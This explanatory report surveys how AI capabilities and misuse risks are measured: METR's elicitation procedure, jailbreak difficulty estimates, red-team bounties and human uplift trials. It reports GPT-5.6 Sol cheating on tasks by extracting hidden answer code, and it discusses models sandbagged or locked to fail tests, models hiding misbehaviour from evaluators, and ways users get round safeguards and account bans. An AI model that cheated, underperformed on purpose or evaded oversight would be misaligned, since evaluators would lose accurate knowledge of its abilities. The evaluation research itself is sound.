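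More time can mean a larger budget for the model or more days for the evaluator. The model's budget is usually a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. In 2024, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would probably not have led to many more successes. Evaluators spend their time finding bugs, reading transcripts and improving the scaffolding, and they can run out of time well before the scores level off.

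None of these substitutes changes the weights of the model under test. If training has made the model very likely to take a wrong step whatever the prompt, the evaluator will keep seeing that step. This happened with the locked models that showed their coding ability only after fine-tuning.

### METR's procedure for sorting failures

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR tries to estimate how much a moderate amount of further work would raise a score, without making the evaluator do all of that work. METR wants this estimate partly because the weights could be stolen. Even if the weights are safe, users of a popular model will try many more prompts than any evaluator can. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while leaving most of the underlying skill intact.

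The procedure begins with basic elicitation. METR asks for at least some fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal, so an evaluator with only an API has to rely on the developer to have done this competently. The model also needs the best scaffolding available, including a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to handle tasks too long for its context. If several versions exist, the evaluator uses whichever scores highest.

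Next, the evaluator runs the agent on a set of development tasks, works out the cause of each failure, and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | How it differs | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it and works on nearly all other tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Repair it, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | A fix is easy for this task but may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |
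| Real | No fix is obvious | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development tasks |

The line between spurious and real failures is often the line between bad habits and poor judgement. METR suggests that a failure of habit is spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a bad habit, but one that errs in both directions is probably poor at judging difficulty, which METR classes as a real failure.

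The evaluator repeats the development runs, fixing problems between them, until every spurious failure has a fix or a patch. For other kinds of failure, it is enough to address all the major types, or the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

The evaluator then runs the final test on tasks they have not used before. If a failure is spurious, or is of another type they decided beforehand to patch, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. All other failures are counted as failures.

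After the test, the evaluator looks for signs that the score is misleading. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the final ones suggests that the repairs helped only on the development tasks. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that they can be solved by a lucky guess. METR treats a drop in the total score after reruns as evidence that the evaluator is gaming the test, since repairs should only raise the score.

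The evaluator also has to avoid scoring the model too high. The model may have memorised a solution, or faulty grading may have rewarded a wrong answer. METR wants specific evidence of memorisation, such as long word-for-word quotation of a published solution, before anyone discards a success on those grounds. Otherwise a developer could dismiss an alarming score by declaring the successes invalid.

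Finally, the evaluator reads every final run that fell short of the best score and writes down why. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR would ideally have a second team check this by trying to find one.

### An example with 100 runs

Suppose an agent attempts the final tasks 100 times and succeeds in 40 runs. The evaluator reads the other 60 and finds 25 spurious failures, 15 trade-offs and 20 real failures. The raw score is 40%, which rises to 65% if the spurious failures count as successes and to 80% if the trade-offs do too.

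The 65% is an estimate of how well the agent would do after small, general repairs. The 80% is an estimate of how well it would do if somebody also adjusted it for each kind of task. That adjustment is reasonable to assume for a user who wants the agent for a single purpose and doesn't mind if it gets worse at everything else, though it would be a strange assumption for a general-purpose product.

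Both estimates may be too high, because a run that fails for a trivial reason might have failed later for a serious one. Barnes's team saw this with GPT-4. If only 15 of the 25 runs with spurious failures would have succeeded after repair, the score is 55%. Rerunning the tasks would reveal this, so it is better than assuming the repaired runs would succeed, though it takes more of the evaluator's limited time. The score also depends on how failures are classified, since a stricter reader of the same transcripts who counted ten of the spurious failures as real would also get 55%.

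METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this method, and that it had no experiments to confirm that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to repair as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". One good experiment would be to sort a model's failures, fine-tune the model and see which failures disappear, but that requires the fine-tuning access that the method is meant to replace. METR also suggested running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check that the lock made no difference to the final score.

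### What further work added to GPT-4

METR's guidelines assume that competent fine-tuning removes the largest and most easily fixed faults. In 2024, METR measured how much fine-tuning had improved GPT-4's performance and how much further its own team could improve it. It used 195 tasks that it expected to be moderately difficult for agents of the time, including fixing a broken server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions with a browser.

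With METR's simplest scaffolding, the base model (GPT-4 before any fine-tuning) succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training, the training that follows the initial stage of predicting text, at 26 percentage points. METR's best agent gained about as much from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then spent what it called nontrivial effort on improving the June version. It added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, rewrote the prompts, and had the agent choose among eight actions at each step. The score rose by 8 points, to 38%. The gain was not statistically significant, so the choice of tasks could account for it. Each score has a margin of about 6 points either way. If those errors are independent, the true gain could be from roughly nothing to 16 points.

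METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to work as an agent. This is encouraging for evaluators with only an API, because developers now sell their models as agents and train them heavily for it. A model that reaches an evaluator today should already have much of the improvement that METR saw between the base model and the June version. An evaluator with only a base model and a day to prompt it would be far worse off.

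The 26 points may be an overestimate, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and chose tasks partly because agents of this level would perform differently on them. The 8 points may be an underestimate because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's hosted service, which offered supervised training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR used the service to train the model that rated actions, but never trained the agent itself on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

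The small gain on METR's office-style tasks is weak evidence about how much fine-tuning would add in dangerous areas, where evaluators most want an upper limit. The tasks resembled work that OpenAI had been training GPT-4 to do. METR noted that abilities that matter for serious threats may be further from that work, and that some easy gains may remain there. Developers have a commercial reason to train a model to fix servers, but usually none to train it in making weapons.

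### What evaluators could not conclude

OpenAI's first reasoning models showed how quickly the lesson from GPT-4 could become unreliable. In September 2024 METR reported that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. The new models probably needed different scaffolding from their predecessors, and METR had only a short time to find it. A little work on the scaffolding had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so the final scores were weak evidence of what the models could do with more work.

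METR published another report in January 2025, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, as part of its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of o1 than the one OpenAI released. Even with careful prompting, testing an unfinished model can't measure what the remaining training adds.

By November 2025 METR had made a more definite judgement about a new model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it relied on more than its own test. It put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives. An evaluator can measure a time horizon through an API, but can hardly tell from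 the outputs how the developer changed the training.

Some uncertainty in capability estimates does not come from limited access. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left too few that it failed. Fine-tuning would not solve this problem and might worsen it, since a more capable agent would fail even fewer tasks. Changing the tasks can also change an estimate substantially. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter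 for AI research were "getting harder to measure".

METR had much better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than evaluators had in the early tests. OpenAI gave it the final model, the raw reasoning and a version called "railfree" (presumably one with fewer restrictions). Even so, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

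METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. According to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the 270-hour figure is an extrapolation far beyond anything the model attempted. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

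If a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can hide an ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it may not have. An evaluator with API access can reword the instructions, which METR believes affects how often models cheat. With fine-tuning access, the evaluator could also train the model on honest solutions and test it again. That might show in some cases whether the model can solve the task honestly, but it might also teach the model to cheat less visibly.

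METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement seems reasonable, but the benchmark evidence depends on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR said that it had not changed any conclusion because of OpenAI's review, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

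METR also worried that if a later model misbehaves much less, it would be hard to tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Fine-tuning access alone would not be enough either, because the answer depends partly on what happened during training and how well the company's monitoring works.

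METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September 2026 and tested it on five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Prompting gives some evidence on the first question but very little on the second, which is about the company's past work. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

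METR had 11 weeks for a separate review of Anthropic. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people building them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so outside readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

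## Estimating how hard users will find it to elicit a behaviour

METR's scores come from skilled testers, so they are a poor guide to what most users will get from a model. Researchers instead estimate how hard a behaviour is to elicit by working out how many attempts a prompt needs, extrapolating from small tests to millions of queries, or timing experts trying to elicit it. Most of the data comes from tests of safeguards, because developers mainly worry about harmful answers that a model is supposed to refuse. An input that gets such an answer is called a jailbreak.

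### What to fix before measuring

Saying that a behaviour takes seven hours to elicit means little unless the evaluator also says who is doing the work and with what tools. In the chemistry exam, a pupil with a chat window and one free hour would find it much harder to elicit the behaviour than a programmer who can send a thousand prompts through the API overnight.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could set these conditions. The user has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on a harmful project. The model is an assistant behind an API. Its safeguards are refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, and daily updates that fix newly discovered vulnerabilities. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what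 such a project would need. A grader then scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the helpful-only model gives).

The number of accounts a user can get matters as much as the number of hours they spend. If a developer bans an account after ten blocked requests, a user with 70 accounts gets 700 blocked tries instead of ten. Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain, so each attempt takes more effort even though the model and its filters stay the same. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of getting accounts separately, since testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the size of that penalty by trying to get round the identity checks.

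Each tester's result is a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after each hour of work, which is more informative than a single time. If a tester fulfils two requests in the first ten hours and twenty in the eleventh, they have probably found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly everything.

The standard of success can also change the result a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had to get answers to ten questions, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the points of a typical answer from a helpful-only model. By this standard, nine of the 113 reports that testers submitted had passing answers to more than six questions. When an answer had to match the helpful-only model's level of detail, no report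 had more than five passing answers. The choice of questions also mattered, since the easiest was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

Anthropic counted the defence as broken only if a jailbreak answered all ten questions. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue for the strict standard because a non-expert needs reliable help with most steps of a long process. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the user has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But a user can combine several partial jailbreaks or find the missing steps elsewhere, and some harms require very few answers. Publishing the number of questions answered at each standard, as Sharma and colleagues did, would be better than publishing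 only a verdict of "broken" or "not broken".

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Users who get past the safeguards may still get much less than the model's full capability, and a test that only records whether the model complied would not show this.

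Past exercises have varied widely in these conditions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts them by the participants' expertise, the length of the exercise, the number of people and whether they worked alone or in teams. It lists some exercises that used specialists in attacking models, some that used subject-matter experts and others that used paid members of the public. The results of these exercises can hardly be compared without adjustment.

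### From one attempt to many

The formula for repeated sampling, which assumes that attempts are independent, also gives the number of attempts a user needs for an even chance of success. Set 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* to one half, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt, and solve for the number of attempts *n*:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.69 / *p*

To have about an even chance of at least one success, a user needs 7 tries with a prompt that works 10% of the time, 69 with one that works 1% of the time, and 693 with one that works 0.1% of the time. At a try a minute, 693 tries take a person more than eleven hours. A program could make them much faster, so the time a user spends depends heavily on whether they can automate the work and whether the developer will notice.

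A behaviour can be easier to elicit than its average success rate suggests. Suppose that 0.1% of the prompts people might send produce a particular harmful answer one time in 1,000, and that the rest practically never do. The average success rate is then one in a million. An evaluator who tries 1,000 random prompts once each should expect 0.001 successes, and will almost certainly report that the behaviour did not occur. After release, ten million queries of the same kind should produce it about ten times. A user who has one of the effective prompts needs only about 693 tries for an even chance of seeing it.

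On a second model, every prompt works one time in a million. The average success rate and the expected numbers of successes in the test and after release are the same as for the first model. But no prompt is better than any other, so a user needs about 693,000 tries for an even chance of success, whatever they type. A well-informed user will find the behaviour a thousand times harder to elicit from the second model, and this difference doesn't show in the average success rate.

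The evaluator could learn more by sending each of the 1,000 prompts 1,000 times. This would take a million queries, and the first model would still have only about a 47% chance of showing the behaviour even once, partly because the sample might contain no good prompt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A user who fails may learn something and write a better prompt, which raises *p*, or may keep repeating a prompt that will never work. In the example, somebody who picks a prompt at random and sends it 693 times has about a 0.05% chance of success, because the prompt is probably useless. The formula is reliable for a fixed prompt with a known success rate, but applying it to a person also requires an estimate of how likely that person is to find a good prompt.

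### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small test

An evaluator can sometimes predict how well the best prompts will work before anyone has found them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by measuring the chance that each test prompt produces the behaviour, called its elicitation probability, even when the behaviour never appears in the test. When the behaviour is the output of a particular sentence, the evaluator can calculate this probability directly from the model's probabilities for each successive word, without sampling.

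The method then extrapolates from the most successful prompts in the test. It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one query in *n* scores at least ψ, then for large *n*

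ln(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to larger *n*. Solving for the score and converting it back gives the forecast:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

If the best prompt's success rate is 10^−*k*, the line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides *k* by the same factor. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the best prompt works once in 10,000 tries, and the tenth-best, which is roughly the best to expect among 100 queries, works once in a million. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore reduces *k* from 6 to 4, dividing it by 1.5. Continuing the pattern gives these forecasts.

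| Number of different queries | Forecast success rate of the best one | Tries with that prompt for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% | About 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | About 320 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | About 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | About 10 |

The model in this example looks safe in the test, but after a million different queries, somebody will probably have found a prompt that elicits the behaviour within about ten tries.

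Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used two Claude models and the base versions of both.

The new method's forecast of the best query's success rate was wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. Many of the rates were minute, though, and fitting a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores gave an average error of about 250-fold. With 1,000 test queries, the new method's average error fell to between about 15- and 30-fold. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so a minority must have missed by much more. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the new method's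 were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-shaped curve.

These results are for the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the term more than half the time. Some developers do not reveal word probabilities, so an evaluator with only API access may have to use this sampling method, which takes far more queries.

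Jones and colleagues also used the method to predict whether someone with a fixed budget would get a better attack prompt from many queries written by a cheap model or from fewer written by an expensive one. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% in cases where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

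The main weakness of the forecasts is the assumption that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Real attackers read the model's refusals and adjust, which the simulated attackers did not do. One new idea from a skilled person could work far better than forecast. The forecasts also depend on only ten test results. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, drawn with repeats from the same 100,000, whereas a popular model handles billions. The forecasts are more trustworthy for behaviour that arises from ordinary use. For example, the researchers used the same approach to predict how often a model would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions.

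Fine-tuning can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but, as Jones and colleagues point out, that behaviour may be too rare ever to come up in practice. Their forecasts account for this rarity, so an evaluator could fine-tune the model to estimate its capability ceiling and use the forecasts to judge how soon ordinary prompting will approach it.

### Expert hours as a measure

For behaviours that safeguards should block, evaluators usually measure difficulty by how long red-teamers (skilled testers) take to find a jailbreak. This measure accounts for adaptation, since the testers can learn from each failed attempt.

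The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how much expert time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

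The size of the improvement is rather uncertain because the estimate comes from only two systems. If useful ideas turn up at random and at a constant rate, a single successful search of 7 hours is compatible with an average search time from about 2 to about 280 hours. Luck alone would seldom produce a 40-fold gap between two equally hard systems, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 100.

The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, UK AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences. Readers can therefore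 infer little about other topics from a developer's figure for its best-defended one.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, this time on requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. UK AISI separately measured the model's hacking ability in simulated networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's warning that these capability results do not necessarily reflect what is available to ordinary users.

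Anthropic has used larger groups and estimated their total hours. For the 2025 test of its filters, it invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The exercise lasted two months, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active and estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. To get this figure, they divided the usage logs into short intervals, counted those in which each person was active, and calibrated the total with the hours participants reported. No report contained answers to all ten questions.

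A universal jailbreak might take less than 4,720 hours to find. Spread evenly, that total is only about 26 hours per active participant, so nearly all of them would probably have missed a method that takes one person 100 hours of continuous work to find. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low pay for expert work, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The filters were also unusually strict. They would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold the system in that form.

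A public challenge with eight questions followed in February 2025. An unofficial page about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the system held for five days before four of 339 active participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a true universal jailbreak. If this is right, the public challenge produced several successes within days, while the two-month private test had produced none.

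Cunningham and colleagues later tested four successive systems. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Reported time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
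| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Cheaper two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this result is for a system that Anthropic could use. In about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. This was the lowest rate per attempt, at roughly a quarter of the rate for the earlier filters, but the difference could be due to chance. If the production version had been no better than the earlier filters, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters also changed between rounds, which makes the comparison less certain.

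No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of such a test depends at least as much on who takes part as on how many hours they spend.

### What expert hours say about novices

UK AISI's experts took more than 7 hours to develop one jailbreak, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. This is almost certainly right for a novice who works alone and starts from nothing, but nobody can tell from the expert time alone how much longer it would take. A novice might take ten times as long, or might never succeed, in which case no multiple of the expert time is correct.

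Clymer and colleagues use the time experts need as a cautious lower bound on the time novices would need. They would hire testers who are better at evading safeguards than the novices they worry about, pay them well for success, and give them at least as much information and money as those novices would have. If the testers need 50 hours, a typical novice working alone should need at least that. They also advise against giving testers shares in the developer, since testers who profit from a release have a reason not to find problems.

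Some features of these tests make the experts' job easier than a novice's. Anthropic's participants learned which of their answers had passed grading and could try again, whereas a novice often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Clymer and colleagues would let testers fulfil requests in any order, while a real user needs the answer to whatever comes next in the project. Experts who know the subject can also recognise and discard errors. A novice who gets past the safeguards in an hour may spend the next month following bad advice. Jailbreak tests don't measure that lost time, but controlled trials with novices measure such effects directly.

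Other features make the experts' job harder. UK AISI's testers work as a small team with limited time, while a popular product has millions of users with no time limit. Testers may also lose interest, which is why Clymer and colleagues recommend paying bonuses and replacing testers who do much worse than the rest. And a tester who must invent a method has a harder task than a novice who can look one up.

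### When a method is shared

Only one person has to discover a universal jailbreak for others to be able to use it. Suppose that a method takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, and that 1,000 people each look for it for an hour a day. One of them working alone would need almost three years on average, but the group would find it in about a day. If the discoverer posts it, everybody else needs only a few minutes to find and copy the post, instead of 1,000 hours.

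In UK AISI's comparison, the 10-minute result came from finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the 7-hour result required a new method. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect what others had already published about the earlier system. If somebody posted the 7-hour method and the developer did nothing, the later system might also take minutes to break. An evaluator should report the time to develop a method separately from the time to apply it, along with the date, because the development time can suddenly become irrelevant if someone publishes the method.

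On this view, expert hours measure only how long a system is protected before someone finds the first working method, and that protection does not last once the method is found. The usual reply is that a developer who hosts the model can see the traffic, ban accounts that use a shared method, and fix the weakness for everyone at once. The more people copy a method, the more likely the developer is to notice it.

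Clymer and colleagues describe this response in detail for their hypothetical developer. The developer collects jailbreaks from its own filters, from the internet and from people it pays to report them, and buys them on black markets when a novice could afford them. It updates the model and filters every 24 hours. Its experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, since the rest of the time goes on the project itself. So if a project needs 60 answers and each jailbreak works for one day, the user will need a new one on each of 20 days. The argument fails if the user can ask for everything on the first day and save the answers. The number of useful answers per day is also an expert judgement that somebody would have to check for each kind of harm.

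Evaluators can also test repairs to safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several altered versions of a jailbreak that a tester has found, giving them to different testers and recording how long each continues to work. This would show whether an update fixes the underlying weakness or only blocks one wording. Few developers publish such figures, but they would be useful given the uncertainty about OpenAI's last update to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

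A developer has more time to fix a jailbreak when the harmful project it assists takes longer. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level because novices needed time to make use of the help, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues invented these settings, and they say a month would be too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm in a few days.

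Monitoring works best against methods that spread widely. If a small group keeps a jailbreak to itself and uses it sparingly, the developer has less traffic to notice and no public post to find. The behaviour is then easier for that group to elicit, but no published measure of difficulty reflects the change. The developer's ability to respond also depends on its control of the servers. UK AISI points out that users of an open-weight model can disable any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch copies it no longer hosts. Once a method for such a model is public, it therefore keeps working on every copy already downloaded.

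## What people obtain from models in controlled trials

Timing experts shows how long they need to get an answer out of a model, but not what an ordinary person can do with the model. Some researchers measure this directly by giving people a task and a model, then comparing their results with those of people who have only the internet. Three such studies came out in February 2026, on medical decisions, biology questions answered at a computer, and practical work in a biology laboratory. People with models did far better than people without them in the study of biology questions, but not clearly better in the other two.

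### How a trial measures uplift

Suppose 200 pupils sit the chemistry exam, and a coin toss decides whether each of them may use the model or only a search engine. If the pupils chose, the weaker ones might prefer the model, which would make it look less useful than it is. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so any difference too large to be luck is probably due to the model. The pupils without the model, called the control group, get a search engine because the trial measures what the model adds to the help people already have.

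If 40 of the 100 pupils with the model pass, and 30 of the 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often report it as a risk ratio, which is 40% divided by 30%, or 1.33. They may also report an odds ratio, which divides passes by failures in each group and then divides one result by the other, giving (40/60) / (30/70), or 1.56. When the pass rates differ, the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, so reading it as "times as likely" exaggerates the difference.

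A different 200 pupils would give slightly different results. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the risk ratio here, the interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.96, so the model might nearly double the pass rate or slightly reduce it. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the researchers' statistical assumptions are right. These include how plausible each value was before the trial and, when researchers pool several tasks, how similar the tasks are.

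Some studies also give the questions to the model alone. The difference between its score and the pupils' scores shows how much of its ability they failed to use. But the model's own score may still be well below the best it can do.

### People with models and people without

The largest of the three studies, by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, tested how well people make medical decisions with a model's help. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a new mother who feels constantly out of breath. According to The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives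 the results for the 1,298 participants, all in Britain. People with a model identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual methods, such as search engines, did at least as well.

The biology questions produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Ten participants with no science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without models. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

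Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues' figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert results. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

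The gain disappeared on one long virology task, where people scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone doing this task had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left people needing to read rather than search, so the models had less to add. A model that greatly helps someone with a search engine can therefore give no uplift to someone who already has the right document.

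Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, without guidance, on five tasks that imitate the steps of producing a virus, using harmless substitute materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

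The main measure, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They later calculated that, at the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models had no effect.

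Other measures slightly favoured people with models. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they did so about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without.

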